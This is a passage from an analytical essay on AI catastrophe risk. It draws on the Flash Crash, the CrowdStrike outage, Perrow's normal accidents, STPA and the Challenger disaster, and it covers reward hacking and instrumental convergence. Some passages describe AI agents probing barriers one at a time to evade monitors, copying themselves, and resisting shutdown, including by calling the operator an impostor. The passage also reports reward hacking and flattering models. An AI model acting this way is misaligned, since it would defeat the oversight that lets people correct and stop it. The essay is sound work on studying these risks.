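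*Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post, reproduces the summary of the regulators' final report, which explains why this was a bad rule. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume even though hardly anyone wanted to keep them. In one 14-second stretch, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The selling algorithm treated high volume as a sign that the market could take more, so it sold faster.

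The E-mini fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) describes how traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the fall to individual shares. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that the Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points within minutes. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Chilton, a commissioner at one of the two regulators, concluded that there was "no one culprit".

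At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to rise. By three o'clock most shares were trading at sensible prices again, and the market closed about 3 percent down.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected to blaming the large order because it made up only 1.3 percent of the day's trading in E-minis, and less than 9 percent of the trading while the sale was under way. The company added that its markets had "functioned properly" throughout and that its safeguards had worked as designed. It meant this as a defence, but it supports Hui's argument, as does the fact that the selling algorithm did exactly what its instructions required. Misuse may also have played a part, however. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that they said had contributed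 to the crash. He later pleaded guilty, though how much difference his orders made is disputed.

The crash is a less convincing example of Virilio's general accident. It was fast, and it spread because markets were connected, but it was mostly confined to one country's markets for part of one afternoon, and a five-second pause was enough to reverse it. In *La bombe informatique*, Virilio had himself called for "automatic circuit breakers" to protect society from the information bomb, and they worked, at least in finance.

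### Does Virilio show any of this?

The sociologist Steve Matthewman tests Virilio's ideas against the same crash in *Accidentology*, published in the journal *Cultural Politics*. Matthewman credits Virilio with drawing attention to the accidents that threaten highly connected societies. But he finds Virilio prefers suggestion to evidence and builds grand theories about general conditions that do not exist. He also thinks Virilio's interest in speed leads him to neglect wealth and overlook how the economic system itself keeps producing accidents and crises.

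The complaint about evidence is easy to support. Virilio told Armitage that automated trading programs had set off the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, but economists mostly blame currencies pegged to the dollar, short-term foreign debt and weak banks. He was more careful in *La bombe informatique*, where he conceded that the crash of autumn 1997 would have been instantaneous and total if financial markets had really been global. He is also casual with his sources, crediting the phrase "accident of accidents" to Epicurus in 1995 and to Aristotle in 2003.

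The complaint about wealth is also fair, though Virilio did say he wanted a political economy of speed in addition to one of wealth. Speed made the 2010 crash possible, but traders paid for fast programs because being a few thousandths of a second ahead of others was profitable. Money also drives AI companies that skimp on safeguards to keep up with their rivals.

The idea that connection can turn many local failures into one could still be right, but it needs better support than Virilio gave it. Some of that support comes from simple probability.

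### A thousand copies of one model

Suppose 1,000 computer systems each have a 0.1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail on the same day is 0.001 to the power of 1,000, or 10^-3000, so for practical purposes it will never happen. Suppose instead that the systems are identical and every failure comes from one shared fault. Then they all fail together, and the chance of a total failure is 0.1 percent a day, or about once every three years.

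In both cases an average of one system fails each day, so the average doesn't show the difference. Most of the time, the identical systems will seem safer. At least one independent system fails on about 63 percent of days, while the identical ones all run without failure on 999 days out of 1,000. The identical systems have a 69 percent chance of going a year without an incident, so a clean record is weak evidence that they are safe.

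Real systems fall somewhere in between. But even if only one in a hundred of each system's failures came from the shared fault, the chance of a total failure would be about 1 in 100,000 a day, which is far larger than 10 to the power of minus 3,000. Shared faults therefore account for nearly all of the risk of everything failing together, even when they cause few of each system's failures.

Modern AI relies heavily on identical copies. A developer trains a model once and then runs the same weights on many machines, for customers who may be otherwise unconnected. A hospital, a bank and a power company that use the same model also share its flaws, whether or not they know it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and found that it had become excessively flattering. Users around the world were getting the same bad behaviour at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

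Copies of a model that share a flaw won't necessarily fail at the same moment. They receive different inputs, developers usually let some randomness into their answers, and a flaw may do nothing until something triggers it. For all the copies to fail together, they must also share a trigger, such as a faulty update, a particular date, or a piece of text that many agents come across on the web. The 0.1 percent in the example is too simple because it combines the flaw and the trigger into one event.

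Copies of a model are also poor at checking one another's work. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 1 case out of 1,000, and a second model that checks its work misses 1 harmful action in 1,000. If their errors are independent, a harmful action gets through once in a million cases. If the checker is a copy with the same blind spot, it may miss the very actions that the agent gets wrong, and the rate rises back to 1 in 1,000. Using a model from another company helps, but perhaps less than one would hope, because developers train on much of the same text with similar methods.

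### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 an American security company, CrowdStrike, sent a routine update to customers around the world. Its Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack, and on Windows it does this by running deep inside the operating system. The update made the software look for a 21st piece of information when it had received only 20. The software tried to read a part of the memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the update because it was also designed for 21 pieces.

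Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some broadcasters went off the air. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

This is much closer to what Virilio had in mind than the Flash Crash was, because organisations on several continents with nothing in common except a supplier failed within minutes of each other. In 2010, different programs reacted to one another through prices, and a pause broke the chain. The computers that failed in 2024 did so independently, after each received the same faulty file, so a pause would have helped only those that had not yet installed it. Virilio's talk of chain reactions fits the Flash Crash better, though he used "general accident"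 for either kind of event.

The 8.5 million machines affected were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Macs and computers running Linux kept working, as did Windows machines that didn't have Falcon or were switched off during those 78 minutes. Most of the world's computers escaped because of this variety, which nobody had planned as a protection. In October 2021, a fault at Facebook took it and its sister services off the internet for about six hours. That outage affected billions of people, but everyone else's websites stayed up.

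### Why a general accident need not be a fatal one

Failures that happen everywhere at once are worse than the same number spread over time, because after a local disaster, help arrives from places that are still working. If the hospitals in one city lose their computers, ambulances can take patients to the next city, unless its hospitals have lost their computers too. This is the best argument for taking Virilio seriously, and it applies to any AI model that many essential services come to rely on.

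He gives no basis for estimating how likely such a failure is. "Every technology brings its own accident" is about kinds of accident, so it would be equally true of a technology that failed every week and one that failed once in a million years. The example of the 1,000 systems doesn't provide an estimate either, because its 0.1 percent was made up. A real estimate would require knowing how often a given model fails, how much of that comes from flaws that all the copies share, and how often a trigger reaches all of them at once.

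He also does not describe a route to extinction. The people who depend most on computers would suffer first in a general failure, and the longer it lasted, the more of them might die from lost medical care, water or food deliveries. But some people depend on computers very little, and others could rebuild. The CrowdStrike outage also differs from the feared escape because those machines stopped when their owners wanted them to keep running, whereas an escaped AI system would keep running when people wanted it to stop. A thousand copies of a system all pursuing the same wrong goal would be much worse than a thousand copies all going silent. The arithmetic of shared faults applies to both cases, but nobody can work out from it whether the first would ever happen or what the copies could then do.

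## Do theories of industrial accidents fit machine learning?

Virilio predicted disasters without studying many of them closely. Sociologists and engineers have studied the records of particular industrial accidents in detail, and they disagree about how well improved engineering and management can prevent such accidents. Their work bears mainly on the middle two claims of the chain, that AI systems will act against their developers' intentions and that people will fail to stop them.

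### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, some water pumps stopped at a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the cooling system, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed. A light on the panel showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

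The operators also cut back the emergency pumps that would have replaced the lost water. They had learned to do this in training, and the designers had not realised that pockets of steam could produce misleading readings. More than half of the reactor's core melted.

The sociologist Charles Perrow built his theory on this case. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article about the theory, he counts four separate failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them, but the failures interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. Perrow thinks the whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

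He calls this a "normal accident", or "system accident". He uses "normal" to mean that some systems will have such an accident sooner or later even if everybody does their job well, not that these accidents are common. He attributes this to two properties of those systems.

A system has interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in ways that are hard to foresee or notice. Feedback loops connect distant parts, one component serves several purposes, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect signs. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a breakdown in the middle has no unexpected effects near the end.

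The other is tight coupling, a lack of slack between the parts. The steps must follow a fixed order without delay, and there are few substitutes if something goes missing, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

A system can have either property without the other, so Perrow sorts systems on a grid. These are some of his examples:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
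| **Tight coupling** | dams, rail transport | nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | assembly lines, the post office | universities, research firms |

A dam failure is easy to understand but can't be stopped once the dam gives way. A university has many surprising interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Only the systems at the top right of Perrow's chart, which combine surprising interactions with little chance to recover, are prone to normal accidents. Perrow thinks that people should redesign, shrink or abandon those that could kill hundreds at once.

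Because such systems are tightly coupled, decisions have to come quickly from the top, where people can see the whole system. But the operators closest to the equipment also need freedom to act, because the systems are complex and only those operators can make sense of small failures as they combine. Perrow doubts that an organisation can meet both needs at once.

### Where AI agents belong on the grid

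Sienicki and Sienicki caution that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to an AI deployment has to say what interacts with what. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) did much of this in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which models one setting, a typical leading AI company whose programmers use an AI agent to write code. They pieced together the company's safeguards from documents that real companies have published.

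In their model, the agent is clearly complex. It reads the company's code before each task and adds to it afterwards, so over months its biases can get into the tests meant to catch them. The same few policies govern the agent, its human reviewers and the monitoring system, so if those policies get worse, all three get worse together.

Much of the information is also indirect. The agent submits its code with a written explanation, and Carlucci and colleagues expect a reviewer who reads the explanation will tend to confirm it instead of judging the code afresh. The explanation is like the light at Three Mile Island, which showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) argue in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that an AI that reports only that something has gone wrong is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading reason.

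How tightly an agent is coupled depends on how people use it. A chatbot that drafts an email is loosely coupled, since the user can read the draft and delete it. A coding agent has some slack if a person must approve its work before it takes effect. An agent that can run commands on live systems has much less slack. In the published record, Carlucci and colleagues found a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, and both Anthropic and OpenAI describe reviewing agents' sessions after they end. An agent can do a lot in half an hour, so the order to shut it down may come too late. Agents that work together may be even more tightly coupled. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that agents that rely on one another can spread an error instead of catching it.

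An AI agent starts out loosely coupled, like a university, and becomes more tightly coupled, like a nuclear plant, as its owners remove the pauses for human approval. A reactor's coupling comes largely from physics and is hard to change. A company could loosen an agent's coupling in an afternoon by requiring a person to approve each risky command, but that would slow the agent down, and speed is usually why the company wanted an agent.

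### Safeguards that add to the danger

Every safeguard added to a dangerous system is also a new part that can interact with the others. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives Chernobyl as another example, because tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown there.

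Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept all this in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* but think Perrow is too pessimistic. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, meaning backup parts and duplicate checks. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. They can limit the damage from an accident without foreseeing every cause. For example, ships carry lifeboats even though nobody can list all the ways a ship might sink.

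A second AI model that watches the first adds redundancy, but it also brings alerts, thresholds and errors of its own. If a company instead takes away an agent's internet access, it removes a whole class of hazards without having to predict how the agent might misbehave, though the agent becomes less useful.

The word "inevitable" has the same weakness here as in Virilio. Williams and Yampolskiy cite Shrivastava and colleagues, who point out that inevitability doesn't matter in practice if the expected wait for an accident is longer than the life of the system. Perrow says that normal accidents are rare, and his grid shows which systems are most vulnerable to them but not how often they will happen.

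### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers, partly in reaction to Perrow, looked for organisations that run dangerous technology with few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations and studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids, among others.

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes five habits that such organisations share. They study near misses, and they treat a lack of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They seek several interpretations of any odd event. A small group always keeps track of what the whole system is doing. Teams practise improvising, and anyone who sees a problem can raise the alarm and halt operations.

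Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, wants people and AI systems to form high-reliability organisations together, with the AI monitoring its own behaviour and everyone else's for anomalies and near misses. He also argues that nobody should use AI where the people around it cannot work as a high-reliability organisation. When police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events, they caught 234 wanted people, but 91 percent of the alarms were false. Dietterich thinks officers with time to check each match could handle that many false alarms. He objects to putting the same software in body cameras because he doesn't see how an officer in a gunfight could do so.

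His last recommendation is that AI systems should monitor their human colleagues for overconfidence, complacency and hubris, and have the power to halt operations when they find them. This is awkward for anyone worried about losing control, because it gives a machine authority over its supervisors, though only the authority to stop work. Similarly, the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier may abort a landing but may not order one. Carlucci and colleagues found the opposite in AI companies' published safety frameworks, which name someone who can expand the use of a new model before an audit is complete, but nobody with a matching power to restrict it. The companies may well have such a person but not have said so publicly.

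Dulac and colleagues think the theory rests on the wrong examples. Air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. In peacetime, a carrier can postpone its flights in bad weather. La Porte and a co-author wrote that the people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". AI developers do not understand neural networks that well, and a company racing its rivals cannot easily delay its work. The five habits are probably good advice for AI companies, but the safety record of aircraft carriers is weak evidence that the advice would be enough.

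### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and one of the critics just mentioned, thinks that Perrow and his opponents both wrongly assume that an accident starts when something fails. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, collect cases in which nothing failed. A car-hire company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When ferries carried the cars with their engines off, the devices disabled them as designed, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

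Their best-known case is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected a landing. But the sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent, and nobody had told the programmers to allow for it. The software cut the engines 40 metres above the ground. Hui called this kind of accident an algorithmic catastrophe.

Leveson sees safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to a process and uses feedback to estimate the state the process is in. An accident happens when the commands don't keep the process within safe limits, often because the estimate is wrong.

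STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is her method for finding such accidents in advance. It has four steps, which the lander illustrates:

1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which states could lead to them. The loss is a crash, and one dangerous state is having the engines off while still in the air.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what sends commands and which feedback comes back. The software commands the engines, and the legs send it signals.
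3. They look for unsafe commands. A controller might fail to give a command that is needed, give one that does harm, give it too early or too late, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. Here the unsafe command is to shut down the engines before landing.
4. They ask why the controller might do that. Thomas (2024) traces the lander's unsafe command to the false signal, which left the software with the wrong picture of where the spacecraft was.

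Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues applied this approach to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). They took the simplest arrangement, a human controlling a system that contains an AI, and went through each part of the control loop to list the ways control could fail.

Many of these ways don't require the AI to resist control. The human controller may react too slowly, or may know that the system should be switched off but refuse because the business depends on it. Regulators may relax a rule after a period without incidents that was due to luck. People may also underestimate what the AI can do, or believe that it shares their goals because it behaved well in tests, when it did so only because it recognised them as tests. A few entries describe outright resistance, such as an AI that rejects a shutdown command by claiming that the person who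 sent it is an impostor.

Barrett and colleagues then tried their list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chats for bomb threats, and found that many entries applied. This shows that the list can prompt an analyst, but doesn't show how likely any entry is. They considered only a system already in operation, and left out groups of agents and AI that improves itself. They did not try to solve misalignment, and they call it an open question whether the approach would work for an AI at least as capable as humans. They suggest that if such a system turned out to be uncontrollable, drawing the control structure might at least show its designers that they shouldn't build it.

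### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for freezing weather, and they feared the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints might fail. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

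For years before the Challenger disaster, NASA knew that O-rings were eroding on shuttle flights, and engineers documented the damage openly. But each shuttle came home safely, and people gradually came to accept some erosion. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. In her account, the people who approved Challenger's launch were competent and believed it was safe, and did not knowingly risk the crew to keep to the schedule.

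A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster. Even if every flight had carried a 4 percent chance of losing the crew, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 38 percent. Dulac and colleagues write that NASA's managers also relied on a second O-ring to back up the first, but the failure of the first led to the failure of the second.

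Perrow doesn't count Challenger as a normal accident, because he thinks people made large and avoidable mistakes. In his view, more careful people could have prevented it. Vaughan argues that the people involved were already careful, but that the organisation had changed what they regarded as careful. The disagreement matters for AI companies because it bears on whether more careful people could prevent an accident.

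In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They take four mechanisms from research on earlier disasters and look for each in the AI industry.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. At NASA, delays to the launch schedule reversed the burden of proof, so that engineers who wanted to stop a launch had to show it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues think that competition between AI companies, and between the United States and China, has put the same burden on anyone who wants to delay a model.

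False assurance comes from past success. A company tests a model, releases it and sees no catastrophe, which seems to vindicate both the model and the tests. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen in daily work. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, exceptions to the agent's permissions pile up, and the number of reviewers stays the same while the amount of code grows. Each change is reasonable on its own, but they all weaken control. Barkett and colleagues also cite the Hugging Face incident, which shows that OpenAI's containment was weaker than the company had believed, but not that earlier successes had made the company careless.

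Structural secrecy means that the division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, even when nobody is hiding anything. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that products were taking priority over safety.

They consider weak outside oversight the most advanced mechanism, and compare it to the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing everyone on board both times. Boeing employees had carried out much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled their own engineers when they objected. AI companies likewise write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. The sociologist Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans to control disasters that nobody has experienced, such as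 plans to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear meltdown. A company's plan for containing an AI more capable than its own staff could easily become one.

The case for outside oversight is the strongest of the four, because anyone can read the companies' policies and see who enforces them. The evidence for the other three is weaker. Barkett and colleagues collected no new data from inside an AI company, and they concede that "consistency is not proof". Researchers might resign because standards are slipping, or because they lost an argument in a company that is learning as it goes. AI companies also talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, though talking about a danger may not stop the drift.

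Another problem is that Barkett and colleagues chose only disasters. They acknowledge that their three cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Perrow made the same complaint about accident investigators, who find conditions A and B at a wrecked plant but never visit the plants that had A and B and no accident. Some companies must have worked under production pressure for decades without killing anyone, and the comparison leaves them out.

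Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell drift from learning. Researchers could compare successive versions of each company's safety policy with a timeline of events. Rule changes that follow new safety findings would suggest learning, while rules that loosen after a competitor releases something would suggest drift. The comparison doesn't require secret documents, but they have left it for future work.

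### Machines that look for the gap

The organisational half of these theories applies to AI with little change. Deadlines, tired reviewers and regulators who depend on the companies they regulate can weaken the safeguards around any technology. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, conclude from this that AI is much less novel than it seems. They reject talk of risk "from AI" because it treats the machine as the disaster, and they accuse people who fear extinction of ignoring what safety science has learned. They are right that a model can score well on a test and still be part of an unsafe system. But their main objection to the extinction fear is about where it directs attention, which leaves open whether an AI could behave in ways a reactor cannot.

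An AI catastrophe could differ from industrial accidents in at least one respect, since the AI might adjust when people get in its way. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island could not respond to what the operators did next. The feared AI would also be working well while pursuing the wrong goal. Perrow's theory fits this badly because it begins with failures. Leveson's fits better because it covers accidents like the Mars lander's, in which software carried out the wrong instruction without a fault. But that software would not have looked for another way to cut the engines if someone had blocked the false signal.

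Engineers usually add barriers because several unlikely failures rarely coincide, but that reasoning doesn't hold when an agent is looking for the failures. Suppose three barriers stand between an agent and the internet, and each stops 99 out of 100 methods of attack. If methods are tried at random and the barriers are independent, one in a million gets through all three. But an agent that can test the barriers one at a time and remember what worked needs about 100 attempts for each, or 300 in all. This example assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts, so good monitoring would help a great deal.

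Carlucci and colleagues ran into this limit with one of their methods, which traces how ordinary variations in people's work combine into an accident. The method assumes that everybody is doing their best under imperfect conditions, and they note that an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors would violate that assumption. Improving a component also usually makes a system safer, as when a reactor gets a more reliable pump, but an agent with the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it gets better at finishing what it starts.

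Past industrial accidents also harmed only a limited area. In 1984, gas from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Perrow argues that hundreds of plants could have caused a similar disaster, but there has been only one Bhopal because a catastrophe needs many conditions at once, such as a large amount of poison, the right wind, and a nearby population with no warning. The American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but the other conditions were absent each time. A chemical plant at Flixborough, England, exploded on a Saturday in 1974, so few workers were there and most of the townspeople were out shopping.

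Perrow became more hopeful about failures that spread between systems. He had worried that computers unable to handle the year 2000 would cause a worldwide normal accident. Many failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. He also credited the people who had spent years fixing the computers.

Perrow's point about Bhopal counts against assuming that a loss of control would lead to extinction. An accident that kills everyone would need far more conditions to come together than one that kills a town, and no industrial accident has come close. But a software agent can copy itself to another country if it gets access, whereas a poison cloud thins out as it spreads. Catastrophes are rare in Perrow's records because the conditions have to come together by chance, and a sufficiently capable agent might wait for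 some of them or bring them about.

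## How could a computation run away from the people who started it?

A program can escape its author's control without looking for gaps in its barriers. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the internet. The network then had only about 60,000 machines, according to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991). Morris wanted to show how weak the machines' security was, not to stop them from working.

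Morris knew that a machine running many copies of the worm would slow down and reveal it. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, drawing on court documents, describes how he had each copy check whether a new machine already had the worm, and move on if the machine reported that it did. He worried that administrators would program their computers to falsely report having the worm, so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response.

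Every new copy of the worm also searched for machines, so even a one-in-seven chance of copying itself onto an infected machine could make the number of copies grow quickly. If each copy contacted one infected machine a minute and none ever stopped, the number of copies would grow by a seventh every minute and double about every five minutes. If Morris had chosen one in 700, it would have doubled about every eight hours. Administrators would have had more time, but the number of copies would still have grown.

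Tom's Hardware reports that the worm infected 10 percent of the internet within 24 hours. Infected machines became extremely slow. A friend posted an anonymous apology on Morris's behalf, with advice on stopping the worm, but the overloaded network delayed the message until it was of little use. Administrators had the worm under control within days. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes how the program reproduced and how the team at MIT analyzed it.

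Morris broke into the machines on purpose, but he didn't mean to paralyze them. The process ran away because the worm made copies of itself, which made more copies, and this required no intelligence.

### Fast and literal

In a 1960 essay in the journal *Science*, Norbert Wiener explained how people could lose control of a machine that was working properly. He discussed machines that learn, such as a draughts program that had learned to beat Arthur Samuel, the engineer who wrote it. Wiener worried that people might give a machine a purpose that differed from what they had in mind, and that it might act so fast that it finished before anyone understood what it was doing.

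Wiener used "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs, to illustrate how a wish can be granted too literally. A couple use a magic paw to wish for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that the machinery has killed their son and that the company will pay them £200. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

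Speed makes a machine harder to stop, which matters if its purpose is not exactly right. People can usually stop a slow machine that takes its orders too literally. The selling algorithm in the Flash Crash was both fast and literal, but an automatic pause was enough to interrupt it.

Wiener's picture looks dated in one respect, because language models usually infer what a request leaves unsaid. Someone who asks a modern chatbot how to raise £200 will not get a plan that kills their son. But developers produce this ability through training, which still works literally. The training algorithm adjusts a model's weights to strengthen whatever raises the score, whether or not the score matches what the developers meant.

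### When the score and the purpose come apart

In 2016 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set much of the research agenda for the following years. They used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain five kinds of accident:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and nobody gave vases any value.
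- Reward hacking: its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it covers its camera.
- Limited oversight: its owner cannot check every decision, and it throws away a phone along with the sweet wrappers.
- Unsafe exploration: it tries out new ways to mop and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- A change of setting: it learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous in a factory.

These are humble examples, and Amodei and his co-authors chose them partly to show that people could study AI accidents without talking about superintelligence.

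OpenAI published a famous case of reward hacking later that year. Its researchers had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

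Searching harder makes such results more likely. Suppose one in 10,000 possible strategies gets a perfect score through a fault in the scoring. A system that tries ten strategies at random has a 0.1 percent chance of finding one. A system that tries 100,000 is almost certain to find one, and it will then choose that strategy over every legitimate one. A scoring method can therefore work well for years with weak systems and fail with a stronger one.

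The agent that ignored the moved coin showed that a perfect score doesn't remove the danger. Researchers at DeepMind described a similar case in 2022. They trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a bot that already knew the order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it too, even though it was now losing points. Visiting the spheres in order and following the other player had earned exactly the same reward during training, so the researchers couldn't have told from the scores which one the agent had learned.

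Developers can fix reward hacking, at least in principle, with a better score. But to correct a wrongly learned goal, they need training situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, so they have to think of the wrong goal first.

### Why a system might keep itself running

The boat went in circles, but it did nothing to stop anyone from closing the game. In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently capable systems would try to prevent people from shutting them down. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Unless its designers took special care, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because doing so would help it play more and better chess.

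Nick Bostrom later turned this into two general claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have goals that people would consider worthwhile. The second, which he called instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals help achieve nearly all final goals. These include staying on and acquiring resources, as discussed earlier, as well as keeping one's present goals and becoming more intelligent. Stuart Russell gives the simple example of a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

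In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave "almost any goal" a mathematical meaning. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or keep running, which lets it choose among three others. If each of the four states is given a random value, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent does better by staying on for three goals out of four. If staying on leaves 999 states open, it does better by staying on for 99.9 percent of goals. Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for a wide class of situations. But their theorems assume that agents choose perfectly and that goals are picked at random, and developers don't pick goals at random.

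Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the argument assumes an unrealistic kind of rationality. In a 2019 *New York Times* article, she discussed Russell's example of an AI that is told to restore carbon dioxide to its old level and decides to get rid of the people who emit it. She finds it implausible that a machine could outwit all of humanity and still lack the common sense to see that nobody wanted this. In a 2021 paper, she traced the mistake to the idea that intelligence is pure reason that an engineer could attach to any goal. In her view, human intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires, a body and a social life, and she sees no evidence that anyone can separate it from them.

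The usual reply is that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a con artist understands his victims without sharing their goals. Language models provide some evidence for both sides. They have far more common sense than the machines in Omohundro's and Russell's examples, as Mitchell would expect. But in the experiment mentioned earlier, human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators and no better at being correct, so understanding people can also serve the wrong goal.

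If agents complete more tasks when they get extra computing power, training will strengthen the habit of getting it, however irrational they are otherwise. Mitchell's objection is stronger against the words "almost any goal", because a system with a jumble of short-term habits may have no stable aim that survival would serve. How far AI systems develop lasting aims depends on how developers train them, and developers increasingly train them to finish long tasks because customers will pay for that. This disagreement is typical of the debate. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse the arguments in a large set of podcast interviews, and found that opposing speakers on existential risk differ mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and seldom over present facts.

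Russell thinks designers can remove the incentive to stay on by making the machine unsure of what its owner wants. He and three colleagues showed how in a model called the off-switch game. Suppose a robot believes an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the average result is +2. If it asks first, and the owner knows whether the action is good or bad, the owner allows a good action and turns the robot off before a bad one, for an average of +6. So the robot does better by letting its owner turn it off.

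The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner is wrong 40 percent of the time, the robot gains nothing by asking. A robot that is 95 percent sure it is right has a reason to ask only if its owner is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. As machines become better judges than people, this reason for deferring to people gets weaker. Developers also can't simply write such uncertainty into a language model, because they don't write its goals.

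### Good's argument, with the missing number

A system could also run away by improving itself. In the original version of this argument, from 1965, I. J. Good reasoned that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

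The argument leaves out how much better each machine would be. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, all of them together would never add up to more than twice the first. A simple equation includes the missing number:

dI/dt = k · I^p

Here I is the capability of AI, dI/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k sets the pace at the start. The exponent p says how strongly capability feeds back into its own improvement. When capability doubles, the speed of improvement rises by 41 percent if p is 0.5, doubles if p is 1, and nearly triples if p is 1.5. Starting from I = 1, with k = 0.5 a year, capability develops like this:

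| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 4 |
| p = 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.39 |
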